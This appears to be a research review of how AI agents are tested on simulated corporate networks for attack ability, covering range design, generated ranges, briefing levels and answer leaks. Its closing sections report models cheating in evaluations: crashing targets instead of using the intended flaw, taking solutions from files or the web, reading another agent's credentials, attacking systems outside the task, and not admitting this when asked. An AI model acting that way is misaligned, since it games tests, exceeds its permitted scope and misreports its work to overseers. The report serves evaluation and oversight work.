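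Singer and colleagues added the record because unaided models had to keep everything in their running transcript. In one run, 108 commands produced a transcript of 54,000 tokens, and one command alone added over 30,000 characters of file paths. A model could easily lose track of a clue from one machine before it became useful on another.

The main comparison tested Claude Sonnet 4 in two setups: with Incalmo, and with a plain command line and a prompt written with an expert's help. Each setup had five 75-minute attempts per network. A network counted as a success if the system obtained at least one target in any attempt. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo and on 3 without it.

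That criterion is generous, but the gap remains under stricter ones. With Incalmo, all five attempts succeeded on 28 networks, and on 9 networks the attempts together obtained every target. Without Incalmo, the model did not succeed in all five attempts on any network, and it never obtained more than 24% of a network's targets. One of the networks where it made progress was a chain in which each host held credentials for another, which suits the newest-foothold routine.

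### Better records or simpler actions

Incalmo changes both the model's record of the network and the actions available to it. Singer and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these changes by removing parts of the system. They tested the first three versions below on a subset of ten networks and the last on three networks.

| Version of Incalmo | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Complete, with ten different models | 6 to 9 of 10 networks, depending on the model |
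| Record and route service kept, high-level actions replaced by 19 low-level ones | 0 of 10 networks with any of the ten models |
| High-level actions kept, record and route service hidden from the planning model | 1 to 5 fewer networks than the complete version |
| Language models carrying out all five actions (Claude Sonnet 3.5) | 0 of 3 networks |

The simpler actions seem to account for most of the gain, because the system never succeeds without them, while hiding the record makes it fail on only a few more networks. When Sonnet 3.5 carried out only one of the five actions, the system could still succeed on all three networks, depending on the action.

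But the programs behind the high-level actions kept using the record after the researchers hid it from the planning model. The program for moving between machines uses it to select the source and target, and the program for stealing data uses it to find the shortest path back to the attacker's computer. On the example network, a planner could request a move to J, and the program would determine that the move must start from F. The high-level actions therefore do some of the position tracking, which the experiment did not remove.

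The zero for low-level actions is also hard to interpret. If a system always fails for some other reason, a record can't raise its score. Models with an ordinary command line and no record had succeeded on two of the same ten networks, so the restriction to 19 fixed actions may have hurt performance. Because the researchers hid the record and the route suggestions together, the loss of one to five networks does not measure the value of the record alone.

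A cleaner experiment would give every agent the same command line and add only an accurate record of its state to half of the runs. Accuracy matters because irrelevant information can make agents perform worse. When Peng and colleagues removed the reference libraries from six attack agents, three scored significantly higher, mainly because the retrieved material had not matched the target. They also identify memory management as a key factor in performance, which gives some reason to think that tracking state matters in its own right, although their challenges were CTF-style exercises.

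The results support the claim that the models of 2024 and 2025 needed simpler actions on these networks, but they do not show how much of the benefit came from the tracking those actions performed.

Incalmo's three failures are more informative about its understanding of network position than its 37 successes. All three networks required scans from outside and again from inside, and Singer and colleagues conclude that the system "seems to lack an understanding" that the two could give different results. This is the distinction between W's reachable services and F's. They propose improving the attack-graph service so that it accounts for subnets and access rules. That would probably raise the score, but the software would then do more of the reasoning about position.

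### From Claude Sonnet 3.5 to current models

One MHBench network is based on the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax. It has two web servers, one of which holds credentials for 48 databases on a separate subnet. Anthropic used this network to compare two of its models.

With a plain command line, Claude Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, decided that the environment was too restricted and gave up without scanning the subnet that contained the targets. With Incalmo, the same model took the data from all 48 databases. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 3.5 already had the strategic reasoning but lacked technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems independently. That may be right, but the model's original mistake was about what it could reach, and Incalmo's scanning action takes the target subnet as an input, which made that mistake harder to make. *Cyber toolkits*, an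 earlier account from Anthropic, reports that all six models tested had at least partial success on this network with Incalmo, so passing with the toolkit is weak evidence about any one model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the task with only a command line in two of five attempts. It found the web server, broke in through a well-known weakness and used credentials stored there to reach databases that its own machine could not contact. This last step is evidence that it could act on a difference in what each machine could reach, though the credentials file also listed the databases' addresses. But without the toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of nine ranges.

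Those limits are now out of date, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since completed AISI's hardest range. In September 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on a defended Active Directory network, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Each model had its own attacking machine and issued commands one at a time, with no menu of tools and no supporting software. Only Claude Mythos reached the end. As the article's title indicates, adding inexpensive software then removed the differences between models, so a ranking made without supporting software may not hold once the models have it.

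The Mythos result rules out a toolkit like Incalmo as the explanation for that model's success, but not a well-learned routine for Windows domains. To test for such a routine, Booz Allen would need to change a rule in the network and run the model again.

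## Building a network in which position matters

An evaluator learns something from changing a firewall rule between two runs only if the rule affects the agent's route. That depends on choices the designer makes before any agent runs, beginning with which machine and account the agent starts from.

### Where the agent starts and what it can contact

An agent that wrongly assumes it can reach the whole example network will try to log in to D directly from W and fail. But if the designer connects W to the database server's subnet to simplify the setup, or makes clerk an administrator on every machine, the assumption becomes true, and an agent that makes it does as well as one that checks.

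AICA Challenge's *Scenarios* (2025) describes five networks from a competition in which entrants programmed attack agents for a simulator. In the first, the agent and its target share a block of about 250 addresses with no firewall restrictions, so once the agent finds the target, it can reach it. In the fourth, they share a block of nearly 17 million addresses, but even if the agent found the target, it would have to go through a separate network first to reach it. This setup exposes an agent that mistakes an address in its own block for a machine it can reach.

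Segmentation divides a network into parts, with rules for the traffic between them. It reveals when an agent keeps a single list of services without tracking which machines can contact each one. In the second AICA Challenge scenario, the target network has three subnets and the agent can see only one from outside, so it has to gain a foothold there and look again from inside. The fourth scenario adds traffic rules that the organisers don't disclose, so each machine the agent gains access to may let it reach others.

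The network may not enforce every rule in the designer's plan. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) presents software that builds ranges and checks, for each restricted connection, that the permitted machine can get through and that a sample of forbidden machines cannot. The second check matters more for a test of position, because a completely flat network would pass the first.

Even working segmentation may not affect the route. Of the 226 ranges that Acosta and colleagues released, 148 have segmentation rules, but only 42 include a step that depends on first gaining access to a particular machine. At least 106 ranges therefore restrict traffic without declaring such a step.

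### Credentials and the machines they work from

A designer chooses both where to store a credential and which hosts it can be used from. In the example network, the ops credential is stored on F and works from F, so the newest-foothold routine succeeds. In the altered network, J accepts ops only from X, so the two places differ. Separating them exposes agents that assume a password works from everywhere and agents that discard it after one rejection.

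Storing credentials on a server also tests whether an agent searches the machines it has captured. In one range by Liu and colleagues, a wiki server holds credentials that lead to the company's code repository, and the code there reveals a weakness in another application. Agents took over the wiki server but did not search it systematically, so they missed the repository and everything beyond it.

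If there are few credentials and attempts carry no penalty, an agent can try them all. In the fourth AICA Challenge scenario, the agent finds a login token with no indication of what it is for, and the organisers tell entrants to try it blindly. That is a sensible strategy when the network has no defender, so the token mostly tests persistence. The fifth scenario adds a defender that temporarily blocks any address sending too many requests, and renews the block if the address keeps sending. This gives an advantage to an agent that first narrows down where the token might work.

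Bad placement can also make a range impossible. If the only copy of the ops credential were on J, the agent would need to be on J in order to get there. Skandylas and Asplund (2026), in *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios*, avoid this with a method inspired by video games:

1. Their program puts locks on some of the network's connections, then removes the locked connections so that the network falls into separate pieces.
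2. It picks one piece at random and puts the agent's starting point there.
3. It chooses a lock on the edge of the area the agent can already reach and hides the key somewhere inside that area.
4. It opens the lock, adds whatever lies behind it to the reachable area and repeats the previous step.

Every key is therefore on the near side of its lock. A key can be a credential for a machine behind the lock or for the router that controls access to that machine.

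### Decoys and dead ends

Adding machines that are not on the attack route helps reveal which agents cannot decide what to attack next. In one of the eight ranges by Liu and colleagues, 15 of the 18 hosts are decoys. Across the ranges, agents spent many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness. The researchers say an experienced tester would rank hosts by the services they expose, the credentials available and how useful they are likely to be for getting deeper into the network.

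A dead end such as X tests whether the agent mistakes capturing it for progress. The second AICA Challenge scenario places such dead ends among the two to four machines in each subnet.

Decoys are too easy to dismiss if every useful machine has users, documents and some history while every decoy is a fresh installation, because an agent can then tell them apart without considering the network. They are too hard to dismiss if nothing distinguishes a decoy from a useful machine until the agent has fully explored it. The agent can then choose well only by luck, and adding more decoys only tests the size of its budget. With a fair decoy, the agent can find some evidence that the machine isn't useful. For example, X's connection records could show that it has never contacted anything outside W's subnet.

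### Routes and objectives

With a single route, the evaluator knows which fact the agent needed at each stage, but the run ends if the agent lacks any technique the route requires.

A network with several routes lets the evaluator see whether an agent can abandon a blocked route and go back. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* includes path-level tests, which follow one branch of an attack tree, and campaign-level tests, which simulate a full attack with several possible paths. The benchmark records when an agent chooses the wrong branch or makes a plan that leads to a dead end. Irregular lists high design complexity as a limitation of the campaign-level tests.

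A success shows only that the agent could take the easiest route. If D also had a login page open to every machine and a guessable password, an agent could get in without going through F and J, so its success would not show that it understood its position. A designer can safely add routes that use different techniques but still require the right position. For example, J could have two different weaknesses, both reachable only from F.

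The objective reveals when an agent wrongly believes it has reached its target. The agent may mistake X for the database server, or reach D under an account that cannot open the data. The verifier in Jiang and colleagues' ranges therefore checks which account acted, on which machine and in what order.

Locks in a network test an agent only if it must open them to reach an objective. Skandylas and Asplund place objectives at random, favoring parts of the network that contain neither the starting point nor a key. Their procedure does not require an objective to lie behind a lock, so an agent may be able to finish some of these networks without opening one. They guarantee that every network can be solved, but not that solving it requires any understanding of position.

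If the agent must carry data out of the network, reachability also matters in the other direction, because D may be unable to contact the machine where the agent started.

### Simulators, containers and virtual machines

The same design can run in an abstract simulator, in containers or on virtual machines. The simulator calculates what each action would do. Containers and virtual machines both run real software, but containers share the core of one operating system, while each virtual machine has its own.

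| | Abstract simulator | Containers | Virtual machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Lowest, since no real hosts run | Minutes to build a small range on one computer | Highest, since every host runs a full operating system |
| Fidelity | Only the actions and results its author defined | Real services, almost always on Linux | Real services on Linux or Windows, with realistic monitoring |
| Repeatability | Exact if the designer fixes the random choices | Good if the designer saves the configuration and clears old state | Good from saved copies, though long runs can break down |

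In the AICA Challenge simulator, an agent picks from a list of named actions and time is virtual. A mistyped command cannot ruin a good plan, so it is easier to separate an agent's reasoning from its skill at executing commands. But the simulator also removes the need for some of that reasoning. When the defender in the third scenario blocks an agent, the reply includes a status showing that the error came from the network. On a real network the agent would have to infer this, and mistaking a dropped connection for a bad password is one of the errors that a test of whether agents understand their network position should catch.

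Containers provide real services and confusing output with modest computing resources. Acosta and colleagues built and checked ranges of 5 to 27 nodes on a single computer. Each range took between 74 seconds and 12 minutes when its software was already downloaded. Others can reproduce the same range from a saved specification and random seed. The team first had to fix faults in the underlying network software, which left old interfaces behind and did not keep sessions separate. In a test of position, a leftover connection could create a shortcut between two subnets.

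AISI considered using containers with extra software to approximate firewalls, but Ghanem said that realistic defensive monitoring would still have been hard to include. Virtual machines require more infrastructure to be kept running. Tung and colleagues used a 46-host network with 37 Windows machines, and infrastructure problems stopped their test runs after 2 to 5.5 hours. Skandylas and Asplund say that an agent's actions are also harder to trace on virtual machines than in a simulator.

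Skandylas and Asplund's generator can produce the same scenario for a simulator and for virtual machines, so developers can train an agent in the simulator and evaluate it on the virtual machines. Comparing an agent's results on the two could also help diagnose failures. An agent that finds the route only in the simulator may lack technique or be unable to extract its position from raw output. If it fails in both, poor planning is a more likely cause. Skandylas and Asplund evaluated the generator itself and did not run this comparison on agents.

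### Networks written by hand and by program

For the exercise that Tung and colleagues studied, experts needed up to 30 person-months to write two attack routes for a three-day scenario. Skandylas and Asplund's program generated 125 network designs in under 17 minutes. The experts produced attacks ready for a live exercise with human defenders, while the program produced only specifications, with no machines running. Even so, the difference in effort is very large. A generator can also produce a new network whenever an old one may have leaked into training data.

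Ghanem objects that generated ranges lose the coherent story spread across machines, and this loss can change how an agent should search. In a real company, the technician's notes are on the technician's PC for a reason, and an intruder can use such reasons to decide where to look. If a program scatters credentials at random, the best strategy is to search everything, and an agent gains nothing by inferring the purpose of each machine.

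Irregular bases its scenarios on real incidents to make them coherent. Its analysts extract the attackers' decisions and the constraints they faced, turn these into an attack tree, and build a new environment around it. Because models may have read reports of the original incidents, Irregular creates the layouts and sequences of decisions from scratch. The scenarios are private, so outsiders cannot check how closely they follow the incidents.

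Generators have improved since Ghanem's talk. In one range by Acosta and colleagues, a foothold on a chat server gives access to a second service, which supplies a file. The agent submits the file to a third service, which returns the address of a fourth. Information from one machine now matters on another, which answers part of the objection. But an agent can still follow these links one by one without considering why a company would have arranged its network this way.

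A language model asked to write the whole network may produce one that doesn't load. When Acosta and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the most detailed instructions they tried, it produced a network that would load for 41 of 50 requests. All 50 loaded when their software checked and repaired the model's proposals. But a network that loads may still be impossible to get through.

### How RangeFactory builds a route

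RangeFactory, a system by Jiang and colleagues, determines which attacks can follow which by carrying them out. It started with 257 vulnerable programs, each in its own environment. One agent attacked each program, and a separate verifier confirmed the result. A second agent then used the access to find out what it made possible. To confirm the capability called "network vantage", for instance, it had the captured machine contact a designated address. The process produced 239 tested units, each with a record of what the attack needs, what it gives the attacker and under which account, and how the agent carried it out. RangeFactory uses these records to reject impossible combinations, such as a weakness that only lets an attacker read files followed by an attack that needs network vantage.

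Another agent designed five network templates based on public descriptions of company networks. Each template has a public-facing zone, an internal application network and a data network, and each of these three parts has one empty slot for a vulnerable machine. Combining each template with four different amounts of background machinery produced 20 configurations. The software then filled the slots in order, dropping a partial route as soon as the next unit did not fit.

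| Stage | Examined | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test single weaknesses | 257 environments | 239 units |
| Combine units into routes | 23,789 proposals | 1,840 candidates |
| Attack each network from end to end | 1,840 candidates | 1,148 ranges |

The team eliminated 92.3% of the proposals by combining units on paper, before deploying anything. In the last stage, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given written guides to the individual weaknesses and attacked every candidate, and 62.4% of the candidates passed. Deployment and a first attempt took 16.2 minutes on average. Each route appears in four networks of different sizes, so the number of ranges overstates their variety.

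### Networks that run but have no proven solution

Jiang and colleagues tested how much the records contributed by comparing four ways of combining units, with 200 proposals for each.

| How the software chose units | Deployed correctly | Solved end to end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| By published descriptions of the weakness and service | 91.0% | 13.5% |
| By tested capabilities | 94.0% | 43.5% |
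| By tested capabilities and known runtime requirements (full orchestration) | 95.0% | 60.0% |

Correct deployment is almost no evidence that a range is solvable, because a random combination usually runs without trouble but the validating agent almost never solves it. Matching tested capabilities produced the largest improvement.

Even with full orchestration, many networks had no demonstrated solution. Of the 190 that deployed correctly, the agent solved 89 on the first attempt and another 31 after a separate agent diagnosed its failures. The remaining 70 would also have passed a check that covered only deployment. Some obstacles appear only when the machines run together. For example, an attack may need the target to connect back to the attacker, but the new network's firewall blocks that connection.

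Skandylas and Asplund guarantee a solution in their simulator, but on virtual machines the guarantee holds only if every attack works and none damages the network. That condition may often fail, judging by the 60% figure, although the figure comes from a different generator. All 226 ranges by Acosta and colleagues passed their live checks, but the solution script automatically tries only some kinds of step and leaves the attacks on vulnerable hosts to participants. Their result is therefore closer to the deployment column than to the column for ranges solved end to end.

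### Looking for routes nobody planned

A successful run proves that a route exists, but ruling out other routes requires accounting for every possible sequence of moves, including those no agent has tried.

A test of position can have several routes, as long as every route includes a move that depends on position. On the example network, the designer can concentrate on the ways into J and D. If D accepts logins only from J, and J only from F as ops, it doesn't matter how the agent got to F.

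To check this, the designer can first compare the intended connections with the real ones, using host-to-host scans like those of Tung and colleagues. Any real connection that isn't in the plan is a possible shortcut, like the one a router fault opened in AISI's Zero Energy range. The scans capture only firewall rules that treat each packet separately, so a rule that depends on earlier traffic needs its own test.

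The designer also needs to test credentials. On a small network, the designer can try every credential from every machine on every target, and any unexpected success reveals a credential that works in more places than intended. An attack-graph program such as MulVAL can then work out the possible attack routes from the recorded details of the network, but it will miss any route that depends on something nobody recorded.

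In a more demanding check, the designer deliberately breaks the planned route by removing the ops credential from F, then lets the strongest available agents attack the network. If one still reaches D, there is another route. Repeating this for each link shows which ones agents can bypass.

The designer can also give the searching software advantages that the tested agent will not have. Tung and colleagues' system tries each attack from a machine in the same compartment as the target, so that a firewall cannot hide a weakness. It then searches for attack sequences by running real attacks, which take minutes each instead of the milliseconds a simulated attack takes, so it can cover only a small part of the possible sequences.

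None of this rules out an unknown weakness. When Liu and colleagues tested agents on web applications, the agents found valid weaknesses outside the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for running AI models. A range built from real software may also contain unknown weaknesses. Designers therefore need to compare the records of successful runs with the planned route, and repeat the search for weaknesses as models improve.

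### Three hops in a line

The ranges by Jiang and colleagues are limited as tests of network position. Every route runs through three vulnerable machines in Linux containers without branching, and there are no Windows domains or cloud accounts. The agent needs its earlier footholds to reach the deeper layers but rarely has to choose between them, so the routine of always working from the newest foothold would do well on these networks.

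Which ranges enter the collection also depends on the validating model. Jiang and colleagues gave a second model, Kimi K3, 150 of the ranges rejected in validation with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it solved 12. If that rate held for all 692 rejected candidates, about 55 would be solvable, and the status of the others would remain unknown. Extra turns and guidance also made a difference. Among 77 failures that the team attributed to the attack itself, 14 became successes with 100 extra turns, and 31 did with a retry guided by a diagnosis.

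The accepted ranges are therefore those that one language model could complete with written guides in about an hour. This filter is more likely to exclude routes that require an unusual technique or a long search. Jiang and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V4-Pro later came third of four models on the benchmark, behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, so its role in construction gave it no obvious advantage. Its ranking does not show whether the accepted ranges are easier than the full set of solvable ones. The team could estimate this by having human experts attempt a sample of the rejected candidates.

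## What the agent is told and how the answer leaks

Once a range has a proven route, the evaluator must decide what to tell the agent about it. If the evaluator puts an agent on W as clerk and tells it only to reach the database server, an agent that fails may have overlooked the ops credential, lacked a technique, or used up its budget working out which machine was the database server. If the evaluator also supplies the firewall rules, the account list and the advice to use ops from F, an agent that reaches D has shown that it can follow directions, but not that it understands its network position, because the briefing had already told it what it could do from there.

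Evaluators therefore learn the most from a success when the agent knew little at the start, and the most from a failure when it knew a lot, so some run the same range several times with different amounts of task information.

### Three briefings for the same range

Jiang and colleagues did this with RangeBench, the benchmark they assembled from their 1,148 generated ranges. They used three levels of task information:

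- L0 gives the entry address and the final objective.
- L1 adds the network's topology, a map of its layout.
- L2 adds the target services, the publicly known vulnerability on each target and the credentials the route requires.

At every level, the agent received neither attack code nor the written guides that the team had used to validate the ranges. The table shows end-to-end success.

| Model | L0: address and objective | L1: plus topology | L2: plus services, vulnerabilities and credentials |
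| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The map added between 2 and 5 percentage points, and the rest of the L2 briefing added between 17 and 36. Each model had only one run per range at each level, and many of the ranges share a route. A difference could be off by as much as 16 points, according to the conservative bound that Jiang and colleagues use for paired comparisons. The gains from the map are well within that margin. All four gains from the rest of the briefing exceed it, though GPT-5.6 Luna's barely does. The map probably helped a little, since every model did slightly better with it.

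A map of the interior is of little use to an agent that doesn't get past the entry machine. In the Kimi K3 runs that Jiang and colleagues kept for later analysis, the model failed to capture that machine 53.7% of the time at L0, although it had the address, and 47.5% of the time with the map. The map also made little difference further in. Of the runs that got past the entry machine, 33% reached the end without a map and 38% with one, compared with 76% at L2.

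The shape of the networks may explain this. Each route is a line through three layers, and an agent on a captured machine can find the next layer by checking which networks that machine connects to. The map saves some scanning, but it doesn't show which machine in the next layer is vulnerable or how to get into it.

If that is right, the map should help more on larger networks, where there is more to scan. Jiang and colleagues report the effect of network size only at L2. The L2 briefing listed the services to attack, but Kimi K3's success rate still fell from 60.8% on the smallest networks to 50.2% on the largest, and the other models' rates fell by about as much. The agents also made 51% to 74% more tool calls on the largest networks. They apparently kept exploring background machines they didn't need to visit, so an evaluator can't assume that an agent uses everything in its briefing.

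### What the fullest briefing mixes together

The L2 briefing lists the target services, which eliminates the decoys. It also supplies credentials, so the agent doesn't have to search captured machines for them, and it names each vulnerability, so the agent doesn't have to diagnose it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the name may also help the model recall an attack from its training data. On the example network, the same briefing would point to F, J and D and include the credentials for ops and dba.

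Only some of this concerns network position. The published results can't show whether Kimi K3 gained its 36 points mostly from the vulnerability names or mostly from the list of targets, so we can't tell whether its main difficulty at L1 was technique or deciding where to go next.

An experiment could separate the effects of these items by adding each one to the map alone and in every combination, which makes eight briefings. The original study took 13,776 runs to test four models on 1,148 ranges at three levels. With one network size per route instead of four, testing the same models with all eight briefings on all 287 routes would take 9,184 runs.

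### AgentCyberRange and its "no hint" prompt

AgentCyberRange, released by Liu and colleagues in June 2026, uses a similar set of levels. Each of its eight hand-built ranges has three to seven subnets. Traffic can pass between subnets only through selected machines that belong to both, so an agent must use those machines to reach another subnet.

The task is to compromise as many hosts as possible. The agent earns credit for each compromise separately, so it can score 31.7% without completing a third of the ranges. The scores below are averages over three attempts.

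| Model | Entry address | Plus topology | Plus specific weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

The map again had little effect. GPT-5.5 gained less than one point with it, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost more than four. With only eight ranges and large differences between attempts, the drop is probably noise. But the overall result is similar to RangeBench's despite different ranges, models and harnesses, so the map's weak effect is less likely to be peculiar to one benchmark.

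The result is more surprising because the map lists the subnets and names the machines that connect them, judging by the example prompt that Liu and colleagues published. On the example network, this would be like telling the agent that it can reach J through F and D through J. Their discussion of the results also mentions hints about types of weakness at this level, but the example prompt has none.

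The prompt without hints already supplied much of this in general terms. It tells the agent that deeper hosts are not directly reachable, that it must go through a machine it has compromised, and that it should look for new networks from each one. It also warns against spending equal effort on decoys and includes instructions for tunnelling tools. The comparison therefore measures what a specific map adds to general advice about position. Incalmo failed on three networks where it needed to scan again from inside. This prompt tells the agent to do that, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 would have done so without the instruction.

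Liu and colleagues also tested agents on single web applications, where the levels more cleanly separate telling the agent where to look from telling it what to look for. GPT-5.5 found 16.1% of the vulnerabilities when it had only the site's address, 32.1% when the prompt listed the vulnerable pages, and 33.0% when the prompt also named the type of weakness on each page. Almost all of the gain came from knowing where to look. If networks work the same way, much of the benefit of a full briefing comes from pointing to the right machines. That is only a guess, because moving between pages rarely requires a foothold, while moving between machines often does.

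### Clues that a real intruder would find

The evaluator chooses what to tell the agent in the briefing, but a test can also leak the answer, usually by accident. An answer leak is a cue that lets the agent find the route without working out its position in the network.

The ops credential in a file on F is not a leak, even though the designer put it there and the agent can't continue without it. Administrators leave passwords in files, and an intruder could read this one only after reaching F under an account with permission to open it. The agent still has to work out what the credential is for and where to use it. A network diagram on F is not a leak either, nor is a server name that follows the company's usual scheme. If the designer removed every such clue, the agent could continue only by guessing, and the test would no longer measure reasoning about the network.

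The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) draws a similar line. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman (November 2025), describes "solution contamination", in which a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. CAISI says this information goes beyond both what the evaluators intended and what would be available in the realistic setting they are trying to imitate. On a range, that means information that an intruder with the same foothold in a real company could not have found, such as a solution file left by the person who built the range.

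A realistic clue can still spoil a particular test. Suppose W holds a handover note from a departing technician that lists every login from W to D in order. An intruder might find such a note in a real office, so it is fair to include it when testing how much damage an agent could do. But an agent could follow the note without knowing what any machine can reach, so a designer who wants to test whether the agent understands its network position should leave it out.

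### Nine leaks and what it costs to close them

| Leak | On the example network | Remedy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of the prompt | The briefing mentions "the jump host" | State the objective and the rules, but give no advice | The agent may misunderstand the task |
| Telling host names | J has the name "jump-to-db" and X has "decoy-1" | Randomise names within one office-style scheme | Names no longer help an agent infer what a machine does |
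| Tool list that fits one weakness | The tools on W include a client for one brand of database, and only D runs it | Supply the same broad toolkit on every range | The agent spends turns on tools it doesn't need |
| Only one weak machine | Without X, clerk can log in only to F | Add machines that accept clerk but lead nowhere | The designer has more unintended routes to check |
| File that exists only to be found | F contains a single document, which holds the ops credential | Add ordinary files and put the credential in a script that uses it | Believable files take time to write, and reading them uses up the agent's budget |
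| Published solution | The model read a write-up of the network in training | Build new ranges and keep them private | Outsiders can't check the test |
| Familiar public vulnerability | The model recognises an old flaw in J's software | Put the same flaw on a decoy, or use an unpublished one | Decoys need more checking, and new flaws are expensive to find |
| Internet access | The agent searches for the range's name and finds the solution | Allow only approved sites | The agent loses legitimate reference material |
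| Traces of earlier runs | A previous agent left a copy of ops on W | Restore every machine from a clean copy | Each run takes longer to set up |

An evaluator can check the prompt before the test by giving it to a model with no access to the network and asking it to guess the route. If the model often guesses that the way to D goes through a jump host behind a file server, either the wording reveals the route or the layout is conventional enough to guess. Repeating the check with a bland prompt for the same network would show which.

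Rules can leak the answer, just as advice can. An instruction to stay off the maintenance connection between X and J reveals that J exists. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends putting rules in clearly labelled blocks and keeping hints and suggestions out of them. The rules should also match what the evaluator will enforce. CAISI once forbade models to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, even though it thought they could reasonably download and inspect the affected program's source code. A model that obeyed such a rule would be at a disadvantage compared with one that ignored it.

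Random host names would remove a leak, but they would also remove information that real intruders use. A designer can instead keep meaningful names and build two matched versions of the network, swapping the names of hosts F and X between versions but leaving their connections unchanged. An agent that chooses by name will then go to the wrong machine in one of the versions.

*Capture the Flags* (2026) applies the same idea to single programs. Its software rewrites a challenge's code without changing what the code does, producing a family of challenges with the same solution. The study built families from 16 public Python challenges and tested 13 model configurations on them, to help separate reasoning from pattern matching. On a range, changing only names and addresses would not be enough, because a model that had memorised "file server, then jump host, then database" would still succeed.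 At least one variant therefore needs a different firewall rule.

Each layer on a RangeBench route has only one vulnerable machine, and Jiang and colleagues took the vulnerable programs from public collections. These two leaks can be worse together than separately, because an agent that recognises a familiar flaw has also identified the next machine on the route. It can do this even though the routes are newly generated and a model is unlikely to have memorised one. The test is still a fair measure of threat, since a real intruder would know the flaw too. It would better measure whether the agent understands its position if some machines off the route had equally familiar flaws.

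### Solutions the model has seen or can look up

The best measurements of contamination come from CTFs. *CTFusion* (2026) tests agents on live competitions, before any solutions exist. According to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), agents in that study solved 14.4% of the tasks in an established public benchmark but only 6.3% of the live ones. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because the live tasks may have been harder. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) gives more direct evidence from the same study, where removing 71 cases of memorisation lowered the mean success rate by 29%.

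Cyber ranges have fewer published solutions, but this may not last. Liu and colleagues have put their complete dataset online, so later models may have trained on it. A high score from one of those models would need closer checking than GPT-5.5's. Keeping a range private only delays the problem. Irregular keeps its scenarios private and still lists contamination as a risk of its full attack simulations.

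An agent with internet access can look up answers it hasn't memorised. CAISI found that GPT-5 and o3 had solved some tasks in Cybench, a public set of CTFs, by finding the flag or a walkthrough online. CAISI's *Background* to the same work cites a Scale AI test in which blocking a site that hosted many benchmarks reduced performance by about 15%.

Some of the benefit of searching is legitimate. In the CTFusion study, web search raised one agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, but *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* attributes only several of the agent's submitted flags to public solutions. CAISI saw agents use the internet mostly to install software and sometimes to read documentation. It now runs coding tests offline but allows software installation and a list of approved sites in cyber tests. AISI, by contrast, had allowed full internet access in some tests to match a real attacker's.

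Tests run under the two institutes' policies measure different things, and choosing between them is easier with a private range. If no solution exists online, an agent can search freely without finding the route, and the result better reflects what an attacker could do. The evaluator may still have to restrict internet access to protect people outside the range.

### Leaks from the test equipment

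An agent can also find the answer in the test setup itself. CAISI discovered that a configuration file accidentally included the solution to a Cybench task, and that agents had found the solution there. The file was inside the test environment, so blocking internet access would not have prevented this.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes a more damaging case. An attacking agent and a defending agent ran on the same management machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator credentials for the monitoring system and every machine the defender managed. The attacker used these credentials to bypass all of the defender's work. The equivalent on the example network would be W holding the passwords for F, J and D because the evaluator kept notes on W.

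The management machine was part of the test equipment, not of the simulated company, so this was a leak even though the agent had to explore to find it. Running the two agents on separate machines would have prevented it but required more infrastructure. Restoring the range from a clean copy would not have prevented it, because the credentials were part of the setup and the copy would have included them.

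### Auditing how the agent found the route

Evaluators can't foresee every leak, so they also need to review what the agents did. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI gave several language models each transcript along with the intended solution, the original score and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and cited the messages that supported its judgement. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every successful cheat it reported.

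Hamin and Edelman report that cheating produced the solution in at least 0.3% of transcripts on Cybench and at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known vulnerabilities. In the CVE-Bench cases, the models crashed the target server by flooding it instead of using the specified vulnerability, and the scoring program counted this as a success, so these cases were not leaks.

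All 14 models in one of CAISI's comparisons tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. Guessing is more likely to work in tests of network position. Many companies have a file server and a jump host, so a route is much easier to guess than an arbitrary string such as a flag.

CAISI's transcripts came from models that are now old, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. It finds that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. These figures also count attempts, including attacks on systems outside the task as well as searches for solutions. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and says that, to the best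 of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected them.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a good substitute for an audit. When AISI questioned models about their conduct, the models did not reliably admit their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore combines an automated monitor with human review and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

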